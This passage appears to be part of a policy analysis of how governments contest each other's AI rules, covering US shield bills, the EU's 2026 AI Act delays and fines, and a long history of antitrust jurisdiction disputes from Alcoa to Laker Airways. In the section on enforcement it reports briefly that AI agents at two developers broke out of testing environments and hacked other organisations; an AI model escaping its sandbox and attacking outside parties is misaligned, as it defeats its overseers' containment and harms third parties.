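None of the bills would clearly cover rules on weight security or testing, because such rules don't restrict expression. In the FTC letter, Ferguson objects to foreign governments that weaken security, and a European order to strengthen it would do the opposite.

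The duty to hand over results is a less clear case. R Street says that the federal GRANITE bill also covers compelled disclosures that would chill expression and violate the First Amendment if an American government demanded them. A developer could cite a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. But test results are closer to factual information about a product's safety, which American governments have more freedom to demand. California and New York already require similar reports from frontier developers, and an argument that defeats the European duty might defeat those requirements too.

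An order requiring refusals is the best candidate for a free-speech challenge, since it singles out a subject the model may not discuss. A court would first have to decide that a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to do so at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI. The developer could also avoid the dispute by applying the filter only in Europe.

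Section 301 reaches furthest because it isn't limited to speech. It covers any foreign practice that is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, which includes services. USTR could investigate a large fine on an American AI company. However, a resulting tariff would hurt European exporters, and the developer would still have to obey the EU's order unless the EU withdrew it.

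A more basic weakness of the shield bills is that frontier developers earn money in Europe, where the Commission can fine them or order their models off the market without an American court's help. Shield laws mainly help companies such as 4chan that have little to lose abroad.

### When a government softens its own law

A government may also delay, narrow or stop enforcing its own law because another government or an industry objects. This dilution reduces foreign companies' obligations in practice, even though the law is not repealed and no other government has blocked it.

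The EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act are the main example. The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to fine those providers began on schedule.

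Critics who blame Washington for the delay have some evidence. The US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models in April 2025, and the commerce secretary later tied tariff relief to looser digital rules. But the Commission had already proposed the delay when he did so.

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had already called for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's main duties. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause the month before. The Commission gave a practical reason for delay, saying that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready.

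The changes fit the European explanations better. The high-risk duties, which depended on the missing standards, fall on many European manufacturers, banks and employers. The EU kept the frontier duties, which fall mostly on American developers. If American pressure had been the main cause, one would expect the EU to have relaxed the frontier duties instead. American pressure may still have made the Commission readier to listen to European industry, and the two influences are hard to separate because American and European companies lobbied for some of the same things.

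Dilution through weak enforcement is harder to see. In September, Crofts (2025) reported in *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine* that the EU's trade commissioner had stopped a fine on Google because of trade relations with the United States. The Commission denied this and said it had not yet taken a decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*. Any delay was short, since the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion that same week.

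### Enforcement despite the threats

The history of threats since then fits the prediction poorly. Trump responded to the $3.5 billion fine by threatening a Section 301 case, according to *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (Fortnam, 2025). Three months later the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on illegal and harmful content. Greer said the trade deal had promised American digital companies fair treatment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). In July 2026 the Commission fined Google again.

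Even supporters of retaliation accept that the warnings failed. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) says that the EU's approach to American companies "has not changed" and concludes that the United States must go beyond threats. The companies have not stopped complying either. Google responded to Trump's announcement by thanking the administration and saying it had worked hard to obey the DMA.

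The Commission may nevertheless be imposing smaller fines than it would without the threats. The €890 million fine was well under 1% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent company, while the DMA allows fines of up to 10%. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how much of that gap is due to the US threats. After the fine, the Commission also offered talks to calm the dispute, according to Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (2026).

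Competition and content rules are also an imperfect guide to AI, which governments treat as a security asset. The Commission's response to recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic is a closer test. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in October and is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission has taken these steps while under threat of a Section 301 case, but it has not yet fined either company.

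### What would count against the prediction

The prediction would be seriously weakened if the Commission fined a leading American developer under the AI Act, the developer paid and changed its safety practices, and the EU kept the duty in force despite any retaliation. A retaliatory tariff alone would not change that, because a government can keep a law in force despite the economic cost of a trade dispute.

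Three events would support the case that governments will block each other's AI laws. Congress could pass a law that penalises American developers for obeying foreign safety orders, which none of the shield bills would do. China's commerce ministry could order a Chinese developer to ignore a European or Californian safety duty. Or the EU could drop its frontier duties in return for lower tariffs. The last is the most likely, because the United States has already asked for looser digital rules on the same terms, and the EU could agree without either side passing a blocking statute.

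## How courts set the reach of antitrust law

A government has less reason to block a foreign law if the foreign country's own courts have already narrowed its reach. Antitrust provides the longest record of whether courts do this, because American courts have been deciding since 1909 how far antitrust law applies to conduct abroad.

US courts at first gave antitrust law a narrow reach. In 1909 the US Supreme Court refused to apply the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, to an American company accused of persuading Costa Rica to seize a rival's banana plantation.

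### A cartel aimed at American imports

The wider rule comes from *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, made the final decision because too few Supreme Court justices were qualified to hear the case.

The US government had sued over a foreign cartel. In 1931 a Canadian aluminium company and five European producers set up a Swiss corporation, the Alliance, which limited how much each could produce. In 1936 they replaced the fixed limits with a charge on any member that exceeded its quota, and agreed that aluminium sent to the United States would count towards that quota.

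Judge Learned Hand held that agreements made abroad broke the Sherman Act "if they were intended to affect imports and did affect them". He reasoned that countries generally accepted that a state could penalise foreigners for conduct abroad that had consequences at home. But he thought Congress could not have meant to punish everyone "its courts can catch", and almost any cut in European supply might have some repercussion in America. He therefore excluded agreements that affected American imports unintentionally.

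The government never proved that the cartel had reduced imports. Imports had risen from about 15 million pounds a year to 33 million, but American production had grown faster, and Hand refused to infer anything from the figures. He held that once the government had proved intent, the Canadian company had to prove there had been no effect, and it had not done so. This made the requirement of an actual effect weaker in practice than it sounds.

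### Weighing another country's interests

In *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976), the Ninth Circuit tried to include the interests of the other country, which *Alcoa* had left out. Timberlane, an Oregon company, wanted to mill lumber in Honduras and ship it to the United States. It accused Bank of America and others of conspiring to stop it, partly by buying up old debts on its mill and getting a Honduran court to freeze the property. Guards then shut the mill down.

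The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of a "direct and substantial effect" on American trade. The Ninth Circuit reversed, calling the effects test "incomplete" because it ignored other nations' interests. Judges should ask three questions:

1. Did the conduct affect American foreign trade, or was it meant to?
2. Was the effect large enough to violate the Sherman Act?
3. Were American interests and links strong enough, compared with those of other nations, to justify applying American law?

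For the third question, the court listed seven factors, including conflict with foreign law, the parties' nationality, where the effects were greatest, whether anyone intended or could foresee harm to American trade, and whether either country could secure compliance. The court thought this weighing especially necessary in private suits. Officials have a chance to consider the diplomatic consequences before the government sues, but a private company has no reason to consider them.

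Timberlane won that appeal, but the trial court applied the new test in 1983 and dismissed the suit. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal the next year.

In 1984 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the weighing of interests in a dispute between airlines. The judges thought courts were unsuited to ranking the political interests of two governments. They also found no case in which a court using the method had declined jurisdiction when more than a trivial American interest was at stake. If they were right, the method added expense and uncertainty but did little to restrain American jurisdiction.

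### The 1982 statute

Congress tried to settle part of the question with the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. According to McIntyre, in *The Ftaia's "domestic Effects" Exception*, the Act's limits on the Sherman Act do not apply to conduct involving imports into the United States. Other conduct involving foreign trade can come under the Sherman Act only if it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic trade, imports or exporters.

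The U.S. Code's *Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations* (2024) does not define "direct," "substantial" or "reasonably foreseeable," and it does not list intent, which Hand had required. The effect must also itself give rise to an antitrust claim. Congress mainly wanted to free American exporters from antitrust liability for deals that did no harm in the United States, and it took no position on whether judges should also weigh foreign interests.

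### London reinsurers and the meaning of conflict

In *Hartford Fire*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) had a chance to approve or reject the weighing of interests. Nineteen American states and private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, who insure other insurers, of agreeing to withhold cover for certain American policies. The plaintiffs said that, as a result, businesses in California could hardly buy insurance against pollution claims.

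The reinsurers conceded that the Sherman Act applied to them but asked the courts to hold back out of respect for Britain, which regulated the London market and supported them before the Court. The justices refused by five votes to four. Justice Souter wrote that there was no conflict where a company "can comply with the laws of both" countries, and British law did not require the agreement. He left open whether a court could ever decline a case out of comity.

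Dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California*, Justice Scalia called the majority's view of conflict a "breathtakingly broad proposition" and predicted that it would bring American law into needless conflict with the interests of close trading partners. He thought two laws conflict whenever they would decide a dispute differently, even if a company could obey both. He assumed that Congress had not meant to regulate unreasonably, and he found regulation unreasonable here because British companies had acted mainly in Britain, under British supervision.

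The litigation was poor evidence for weighing interests. The trial judge applied the *Timberlane* factors and dismissed the claims, but the Ninth Circuit applied the same factors and reinstated them. Scalia then used a similar list and thought that such factors would rarely point "more clearly" against applying American law. Transnational Litigation Blog notes that he quoted the half of one factor about where the conduct took place but omitted the half about its effects. Scalia later turned against such case-by-case adjustment, calling it "a recipe for endless litigation and confusion".

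Neither opinion relied on the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which a US statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Scalia wrote that earlier decisions had already settled the question for the Sherman Act. A new federal AI statute would have no such precedent, and the Court has applied the presumption more strictly since 2010, when it limited the reach of securities law in *Morrison*.

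### Foreign buyers of vitamins

The U.S. Supreme Court case *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd v. Empagran S.A.* (2004) arose from a worldwide vitamin cartel that had raised prices in the United States and elsewhere. According to The New York Times, five companies from Australia, Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine sued in U.S. courts for triple damages on behalf of buyers overseas.

The Court ruled unanimously against them, assuming that their harm abroad was independent of the harm to Americans. Justice Breyer interpreted the 1982 statute using the principle that courts should read unclear statutes to avoid "unreasonable interference" with other nations' authority. Germany, Canada and Japan had objected that American damages would upset their enforcement. For example, a cartel member might not confess to the German authorities in return for leniency if confessing exposed it to triple damages in America.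 Breyer also refused to make judges weigh foreign interests case by case, which he considered "too complex to prove workable".

The buyers also argued, according to the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop, that the cartel could keep prices high abroad only because it kept them high in America too. Otherwise, traders could have bought cheap vitamins in America and resold them abroad. The Court sent this argument back to the appeals court, which rejected it in 2005. It held that the American effect had to be the proximate, or legally close, cause of the foreign harm. Even if foreign prices would have fallen without the American overcharge, that link was too indirect.

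The legal scholar Ralf Michaels objects that judicial restraint can also harm people. As Transnational Litigation Blog summarises his argument, when courts refuse to apply American law to conduct that nearly every country condemns, they can leave poorer countries unprotected against powerful companies. Ecuador, for example, might have had nobody able to pursue a Swiss vitamin maker.

### The Chinese vitamin C case

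American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C in 2005 for fixing export prices. The makers did not deny coordinating but said Chinese law had required it, and China's Ministry of Commerce filed a statement agreeing. The trial judge was unconvinced, partly because China had told the World Trade Organization that it had stopped administering vitamin C exports. A jury found for the buyers in 2013, and the judge awarded about $147 million.

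The Second Circuit threw out the award in 2016 because it considered itself bound by any reasonable statement from a foreign government about its own law. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Ginsburg wrote that judges owe such a statement "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. They should weigh how clear and well supported it is, why the government made it, and whether it fits the government's earlier statements.

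The case returned to the Second Circuit, which dismissed it in 2021 by two votes to one. The majority read the Chinese rules for itself and concluded that the makers could not have exported lawfully without fixing prices. This was a true conflict under *Hartford*, and the majority held that China's interests outweighed those of the United States. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

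Transnational Litigation Blog considers the ruling wrong and would excuse a company only under the doctrine of foreign state compulsion. That doctrine requires proof that the company faced severe sanctions for disobeying its own government and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The Chinese makers had proved neither.

The ruling also gives governments that want to shield their companies from American damages an awkward incentive to order anticompetitive conduct rather than merely permit it. The reinsurers lost because Britain had only permitted their agreement, while the Chinese companies won because China could say that it had required them to fix prices.

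### The European route

European judges took longer to accept effects as a ground for jurisdiction, and first found other reasons for applying European law to foreign companies.

*Dyestuffs* (1972) arose after the Commission fined several dye makers for raising prices together. One of them was ICI, a British company, and Britain was not yet a member of the European Community. Advocate General Mayras, who advised the Court of Justice, recommended an effects test. The Court instead treated ICI and its subsidiaries in the Community as a single undertaking. It reasoned that ICI itself had acted inside the common market because the subsidiaries had raised prices on its instructions.

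*Wood Pulp* (1988) concerned pulp producers in Finland, the United States, Canada and elsewhere, some of whom had no European subsidiary. The Court of Justice held that jurisdiction depended on where the producers had implemented their agreement, and that they had implemented it in the Community by selling to customers there, whether directly or through subsidiaries or agents. The American producers pointed out that US law exempted export cartels. The Court replied that the exemption did not require anyone to form a cartel, so they could have obeyed both laws. The US Supreme Court adopted much the same reasoning five years later. In 1993 the Court of Justice annulled most of the Commission's findings because the Commission had not proved collusion on prices, but the 1988 ruling on jurisdiction stood.

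In *Gencor* (1999), two companies wanted to merge their South African platinum mines. The South African authorities did not object, but the Commission prohibited the merger, and the EU's lower court upheld the ban. The court held that the Commission could act where a merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community. Customers would suffer only once the merged company raised prices, but the court still called the effect immediate because the merger would at once create conditions in which raising prices made economic sense. As in *Wood Pulp*, the court found no conflict, because South Africa had allowed the merger but had not required it.

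In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted this effects test for anticompetitive conduct as well. The Commission had fined the American chip maker €1.06 billion in 2009, partly for paying the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to delay or cancel laptops that used a rival's processors. Intel argued that it had supplied Lenovo in China. The Court held that probable effects in Europe were enough, and that the Commission could judge Intel's strategy as a whole instead of each agreement separately. Advocate General Wahl, by contrast, had doubted that the Lenovo agreements had a substantial European effect of their own, and had warned against treating weak links to Europe as sufficient. The lower court annulled the fine in 2022 on other grounds.

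### A model that its developer never sold in the country

Suppose a developer in country A trains a model and sells it everywhere except country B. A criminal in a third country uses it to shut down a chain of hospitals in B. B's regulator wants to fine the developer for releasing the model without testing it for this danger.

The antitrust judgments would not bind a court interpreting an AI statute, but judges could borrow their tests and apply them to public safety instead of trade.

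| Test | Question for the court | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Alcoa* | Did the developer mean to affect B, and did it? | It affected B without meaning to, so the test fails |
| *Timberlane* | Are B's interests and links strong enough compared with A's? | Uncertain: grave harm in B, but a foreign company acting abroad |
| 1982 statute | Was the effect direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable? | Substantial, and probably foreseeable; directness is doubtful |
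| *Dyestuffs* | Did a subsidiary in B act on the developer's orders? | No |
| *Wood Pulp* | Did the developer implement its conduct in B? | No, since it sold nothing there |
| *Gencor* and *Intel* | Was an immediate and substantial effect foreseeable? | Substantial, and probably foreseeable; immediacy is doubtful |

The main obstacle is that the criminal's decision comes between the developer's release and the harm. American appeals courts disagree about how directly the conduct must cause the effect under the 1982 statute. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit required the effect to follow as "an immediate consequence" of the defendant's conduct, and harm from a stranger's later crime would probably fail that test. The Seventh Circuit in 2012 and the Second Circuit in 2014 required only a reasonably close causal connection. B has a fair case under their approach, because misuse is the danger that testing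 before release is meant to reduce.

*Gencor* might also help B. If a merger has an immediate effect because it creates the conditions for higher prices, releasing an untested model might have one because it creates the conditions for an attack. The analogy is imperfect because the merged platinum company would itself have raised prices and profited, whereas the developer gains nothing when a stranger uses its model to attack a hospital.

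Foreseeability is easier to prove. If the developer's own tests, or published tests of similar models, had shown that the model could run such an attack, the developer could hardly claim that one was unforeseeable. Not testing would help a developer little, because the standard under the American statute is what was *reasonably* foreseeable. But an attacker could strike hospitals in any country, so the harm would be about equally foreseeable in all of them. Foreseeability helps to identify which countries a cartel will affect, but it hardly narrows the list for a model that anyone can misuse against anyone.

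Hand's intent requirement would greatly shorten the list of countries with a claim. It would also exclude accidents and misuse by third parties, which are most of what AI safety laws exist to prevent. A court that adopted the requirement would avoid many overlapping claims, but it would do so by denying the victims' own country a claim.

A safety regulator wants to act before anyone is hurt, but *Alcoa* requires an actual effect. *Gencor* is the better precedent for such a regulator because the Commission banned the merger before it could harm any European customer.

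These difficulties matter most for South Korea's Act, whose reach depends on effects. A Korean judge who wanted to limit that reach could follow Hand and interpret the Act's general words in light of the limits that nations customarily observe.

### Who brought the case

Courts have restrained private plaintiffs more than they have restrained governments. According to a note in *Timberlane*, the US Justice Department had filed about 248 foreign trade antitrust cases by May 1973 and had lost none for lack of jurisdiction. All four of the European cases were challenges to the Commission, and the courts upheld its jurisdiction each time. By contrast, the foreign private buyers in *Empagran* lost, even though the Justice Department had already obtained a $500 million fine from Roche, the cartel's leading member.

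A cartel in LCD screens allows a closer comparison, because the government and a private company, Motorola, pursued the same Taiwanese manufacturer, AU Optronics. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit upheld AU Optronics's criminal conviction and $500 million fine, while the Seventh Circuit rejected nearly all of Motorola's claim for damages, mainly because its foreign subsidiaries had bought the screens abroad.

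The pattern has exceptions. Private plaintiffs won on jurisdiction in *Hartford*, alongside the states, and the 1982 statute limits government cases too. The Justice Department's record may also partly reflect its choice of cases. The Ninth Circuit observed that most litigated cases had involved fairly obvious offences with clear effects in America, and prosecutors can drop a doubtful case before a judge sees it. If so, some of the restraint comes from officials, who can stop exercising it when their government's policy changes.

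How many of these judgments involved a true conflict depends on the definition. Under the *Hartford* definition, only the vitamin C ruling did, and Transnational Litigation Blog disputes even that. Under Scalia's definition, *Hartford* itself did, and *Gencor* probably did too. The narrower *Hartford* definition is the right one for deciding whether a developer can obey two laws, but it is a poor guide to disputes between governments. Britain told the Supreme Court in *Hartford* that the case raised a significant conflict with British law and policy, and the Court's contrary finding did not resolve Britain's objection.

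AI developers can take only limited comfort from this record, because government bodies enforce the main frontier duties, and courts have usually upheld the jurisdiction of similar bodies in antitrust cases. One usual reason for trusting a government plaintiff is also weaker in California, because a state attorney general has no foreign ministry to warn of diplomatic harm. State attorneys general brought *Hartford*, and the Court did not ask them to show more restraint than the federal government.

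## How governments fought over antitrust jurisdiction and came to cooperate

When American courts applied antitrust law to foreign companies, those companies' governments often resisted. The longest fight began over uranium in 1976 and led several countries to pass blocking statutes. In 2001, the same countries' competition agencies founded a network to develop common practices.

### The uranium cartel

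In the 1960s Westinghouse, an American maker of nuclear reactors, attracted buyers by promising them cheap fuel for years ahead, but it did not own enough uranium to keep the promise. According to Maher's *Antitrust Fall-Out*, uranium cost about $4 a pound when Westinghouse made the promise and later jumped to $40. In September 1975 the company announced that it could not deliver, and its customers sued.

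The United States closed its market to foreign uranium in the 1960s, and in 1972 producers elsewhere began fixing prices and dividing up sales, with the participation of the Australian, Canadian, French and South African governments. After this cartel was discovered, Westinghouse sued 29 American and foreign producers in Chicago in October 1976. It sought treble damages, which give a successful antitrust plaintiff in the United States three times its loss. Some estimates put its claim at $6 billion.

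Much of the evidence was abroad, and other countries would not hand it over. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously refused Westinghouse's request for evidence. The casebook chapter *Unsolvable Conflicts* explains that the request was too broad for British law and that the witnesses could refuse to incriminate themselves. The US Justice Department tried to help by offering the witnesses immunity, but this backfired because it showed the Lords that American prosecutors wanted the evidence too, and the treaty Westinghouse was relying on covered only civil and commercial cases.

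Australia's parliament gave the attorney-general power to forbid the production of evidence. Maher recounts in *Time, Uranium and the Legislative Process* that both houses passed the bill on one evening in less than three hours. Yingling's *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation* reports that ten companies refused to produce documents because of the laws of the countries where the documents were held. In Canada, Australia and South Africa, producing documents about uranium marketing was a crime. Getty Oil faced a true conflict, since the Chicago court demanded papers from its Australian subsidiary and removing them from Australia would have been an offence.

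Nine foreign defendants refused to appear. In January 1979 the judge entered judgment against them and restricted transfers of more than $10,000 out of the United States. One subsidiary then sent its Canadian parent $3.9 million by writing 481 cheques in amounts just under the limit (Campbell, 1980, *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation*). Four governments filed briefs disputing the court's jurisdiction, and Judge Campbell found it shocking that they had "subserviently" presented the absent companies' case.

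Australia passed a second statute in 1979 and used it to bar enforcement of the Chicago judgment. But in 1981 the four Australian-based defendants settled for more than $10 million, with their government's approval. Maher attributes this mainly to the companies' interests in the United States, which had the world's largest uranium market. The blocking laws had protected their Australian assets but not their American ones. Maher adds that a government serious about sovereignty would have forbidden the payment.

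The US government was more cautious than Westinghouse. It brought one minor criminal charge, against the American company Gulf Oil, although Justice Department staff had unanimously recommended going further. Maher thinks the government held back because of Canadian diplomacy.

In June 1982 the United States and Australia agreed to notify each other of policies and investigations that might cause a clash, and to consult about them. For private lawsuits, which had caused the trouble, the United States promised only to convey Australia's views to the court.

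### Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act

Britain's response was more ambitious. The UK Parliament's *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* covers most of the ways in which a foreign court or agency might reach a British company:

- Section 1 applies when a foreign measure regulating international trade threatens British trading interests by governing conduct outside that foreign country. The minister can order companies to report any demands they receive, and can forbid them to comply.
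- Under section 2, the minister can forbid companies to give a foreign authority commercial documents held outside its territory. Possible grounds include harm to British sovereignty or security, and a request that does not specify particular documents.
- Section 3 makes disobedience a crime, punishable by a fine. It does not punish foreigners for what they do abroad.
- Section 4 stops British courts from collecting evidence for a foreign court if the request infringes British sovereignty. A minister's certificate settles the point.
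- Section 5 forbids British courts to enforce a foreign judgment for multiple damages. The ban covers the whole judgment, including the part that compensates the plaintiff.
- Section 6 lets a defendant that has already paid multiple damages sue the plaintiff in Britain to recover the excess over compensation.

Suppose an American court finds that a British company caused a loss of $10 million and trebles the award to $30 million. If the company pays it all, it can recover $20 million under section 6. If it has paid only $15 million, the Act treats a third of that as compensation, so the company can recover $10 million. It can recover nothing if the lawsuit concerned only its business inside the United States. Recovery depends on the American plaintiff having assets to seize in Britain or in a country that has agreed to enforce such claims.

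Some American lawyers proposed countermeasures. *Enjoining the Application of the British Protection of Trading Interests Act* (1981), a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argued that American courts should forbid companies from using section 6. Others suggested a "double clawback" statute to recover whatever a British court had taken back, but Congress never passed one.

Ministers rarely used their powers. According to a list in Hansard (1993), the record of parliamentary proceedings, they made orders in only four cases in thirteen years. Two dealt with American trade sanctions, on a Soviet gas pipeline and on Cuba, and one with an Australian merger law. Only one dealt with American antitrust law, which had prompted the Act. Ministers also issued a few separate directions about documents.

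The ban on enforcing multiple damages applies without an order, so it may have discouraged claims that nobody ever recorded. The recovery clause was almost unused. Twenty Essex's *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Limited [2020] EWCA Civ 599* reports that the first known English judgment under it came in 2018, in a dispute between two software companies. Barristers from Twenty Essex represented the winner, World Programming, which had lost a $79 million judgment in North Carolina.

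### Laker Airways

The one antitrust order came from the collapse of Laker Airways, a British company that sold cheap flights between London and New York. It went out of business in February 1982. Its liquidator sued American, British and other European airlines in Washington, alleging that they had conspired to undercut Laker and to stop lenders from rescuing it. Courts in the two countries then issued rival orders:

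1. In January 1983 an English court temporarily barred Laker from pursuing the British airlines in America. The American judge, Harold Greene, barred the remaining defendants from seeking similar orders.
2. In May the English judge decided that the British airlines had no right to stop the case.
3. In June the British government used the 1980 Act to forbid compliance with American antitrust measures against British airlines on the routes in question, and to forbid the production of documents held in Britain.
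4. In July the English Court of Appeal held that this order had made the American case "wholly untriable", since the airlines could not use their own papers to defend themselves. It told Laker to drop its claims against them.
5. In July 1984 the House of Lords lifted that injunction. No English court could hear Laker's American claim, so stopping the lawsuit would have meant deciding it against Laker without a trial.

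The American appeals court had meanwhile upheld Greene's orders. Wilkey (1984), writing for the majority, thought such a confrontation would probably end either with one state giving in or in a deadlock that frustrated everyone. He thought diplomats could find a compromise but judges could not, because British policy defined Britain's interest "solely in terms of preventing realization of United States interests".

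The Lords' ruling did not end the conflict either, because the ban on handing over documents remained. The British airlines also considered asking Parliament for a law to stop Laker's suit. In *Laker Airways Ltd. v. Pan American World Airways*, Greene (1984) rejected their argument that the US Constitution protected this lobbying.

The dispute ended through a presidential decision and a financial settlement. President Reagan closed a criminal investigation into the same events in November 1984. A British telegram in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Legal Procedure* file reported his decision to London. The airlines settled the private suit in 1985 for roughly $48 million, most of it for Laker's creditors. The British government wanted the case to end because it was preparing to sell British Airways, and papers in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *PREM19/1665* (2014) file show that a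 minister briefed Thatcher on the negotiations.

Neither case ended in the stalemate Wilkey feared. Defendants with American business paid to end the litigation, but the governments kept their positions and the cases produced no common rule.

### The agreements of 1991 and 1998

The European Commission and the United States signed a cooperation agreement in September 1991. Each promised to notify the other of cases that might affect the other's important interests, to coordinate investigations of the same conduct, and to consider the other's interests before acting. The agreement also introduced "positive comity", in which one side asks the other to act against conduct on the other's territory. France objected that the Commission had no power to conclude such a treaty, and the Court of Justice agreed in 1994, so the EU's member states had to approve it again the next year.

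In 1997 the Justice Department used positive comity to ask the Commission to investigate complaints that European airlines favoured their own booking system, Amadeus, over an American rival, Sabre. The Commission closed the case in 2000 after Air France promised equal treatment. Under a second agreement, signed in 1998, the side making such a request would normally suspend its own investigation if the conduct did not directly harm its consumers. The agreement excluded mergers, whose reviews have legal deadlines. Formal requests have been rare, partly because agencies seldom want to wait years for another authority to finish a case they care about.

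Waivers have mattered more in practice. The agreements do not let agencies exchange confidential information that their own laws protect, but a company can consent to the exchange. Microsoft did so in 1994, and the Justice Department and the Commission negotiated matching settlements with it. Waivers later became routine in large mergers. Companies have good reason to grant them, because contradictory remedies or a late surprise could stop a deal.

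### Boeing and General Electric

The 1991 agreement was already in force when the two worst merger disputes broke out. In July 1997 the Federal Trade Commission approved Boeing's takeover of McDonnell Douglas because it judged that McDonnell Douglas was no longer a serious competitor in passenger aircraft. The European Commission feared that the merger would strengthen Boeing, which already had 64% of the world market. It also objected to contracts that made Boeing the exclusive supplier of three American airlines for twenty years. President Clinton raised the possibility of trade retaliation if Europe blocked the deal, and the Pentagon argued that a ban would harm American defence.

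Boeing made concessions before either government had to back down. It promised not to enforce the exclusive contracts, to sign no new ones for ten years, and to license to competitors some patents that came from publicly funded research. The Commission approved the merger on 30 July. The two agencies had disagreed less than their governments' statements suggested, since the FTC had also called the exclusive contracts potentially troubling.

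In the second dispute, the Justice Department agreed in May 2001 to let General Electric buy Honeywell for about $42 billion if it sold Honeywell's helicopter engine business. Two months later the Commission prohibited the deal. It expected the merged company to sell GE's engines and Honeywell's aircraft electronics as a package, and to use GE's aircraft-leasing business to favour its own products. American officials replied that packages might lower prices, and that Europe was protecting competitors rather than competition.

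The companies abandoned the merger, and the United States did not retaliate. In 2005 the EU's lower court upheld the ban because the companies' engine businesses overlapped, but found that the Commission had not proved its theory about packages.

The agencies had consulted each other throughout both cases. Consultation could not resolve their disagreement about what harms competition, and the regulator in the strictest large market can block a merger that others approve. But it did give officials a way to keep discussing the disagreement afterwards. In 2002 the two sides published best practices for reviewing mergers together, covering timetables, waivers and remedies. The Commission also hired a chief economist and revised its merger rules, though probably more because of defeats in the EU's own courts than because of American criticism.

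### Common practices without a treaty

In October 2001, agencies from fourteen jurisdictions launched the International Competition Network. An American advisory committee had proposed a similar network in 2000, before GE's merger failed. The network now has well over a hundred member agencies. It cannot bind them, and governments never agreed on a binding alternative. World Trade Organization members dropped competition from their negotiations in 2004.

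Some countries required companies to notify a merger because of their worldwide sales, even if they did almost no local business. In its recommended practices for merger review, the network advises a country to review a merger only if it has a material link to that country, measured by objective figures such as local sales. Germany followed this advice in 2009, when it began to require significant German sales from a second party to the merger. Countries that follow the advice voluntarily limit their effects jurisdiction by not reviewing mergers with small local effects.

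Leniency programmes, which spare the first cartel member to confess from punishment, spread in the same period. The Justice Department received about one application a year until 1993, when it made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation. Applications then rose to more than one a month. The EU adopted a programme in 1996 and made it more predictable in 2002, and dozens of countries now have one. A member of a worldwide cartel has to confess in several countries at once, because confessing in only one may expose it in the others. This gives it a reason to let the agencies share what it tells them. In February 2003 American, European, Canadian and Japanese officials coordinated surprise inspections of plastics-additive makers.

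### Whose competition law other countries copied

Many of these agencies enforce similar statutes, mostly modeled on European law. *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law* (Bradford, Chilton, Linos and Weaver, 2019) compared the rules and wording of the world's competition statutes with those of the United States and the EU. It grew out of a project that coded the competition laws of 130 jurisdictions from 1889 to 2010. The paper found that countries had followed the EU more widely than the United States, although the American statute is 67 years older than the EU's founding treaty.

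EU competition law may have spread to other countries for two reasons. The EU promoted its model through trade agreements that required partners to adopt competition rules. Its law was also easier to copy than American antitrust law, because it sets out prohibitions in a few articles and has an administrative agency enforce them. American antitrust relies on short, open-ended statutes and a century of court decisions.

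The study measures what statutes contain, and a country can copy a prohibition that its agency seldom enforces. Governments whose laws shared wording still disagreed over individual mergers. Copying did give most governments a competition agency with a professional interest in catching cartels, which some of those governments had once organised themselves.

### What caused the cooperation

The best explanation for this cooperation is that governments came to share the aim of antitrust law. In the 1970s Australia objected to American jurisdiction over its uranium producers, but Maher found that its main political parties also agreed that competition had no place in the international mineral trade. Wilkey similarly thought that Britain would not have intervened if Laker had sued for fraud rather than antitrust violations. By July 1981 Canada was prosecuting six of its own uranium producers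 over a cartel the government had once supported. Britain, which had defended its companies against treble damages, made cartels a crime in 2002.

Repeated dealings helped, but they were not enough by themselves. The United States and Canada had consulted on antitrust for about twenty years before the uranium case, without much success, according to Maher. Consultation worked better once both countries' agencies wanted to catch the same cartels. Officials who handle many cases together also learn whom to call and which promises the other side keeps, which may explain why GE's defeat led to a working group instead of a tariff.

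The costs to companies explain how governments cooperated better than why they did. One defendant in the uranium case was spending $170,000 a month on lawyers, which led it to settle but did not bring the governments closer together. Merging companies wanted faster and more consistent decisions, and they could help by signing waivers. Cooperation therefore went furthest in mergers and in cartel cases where a company had confessed.

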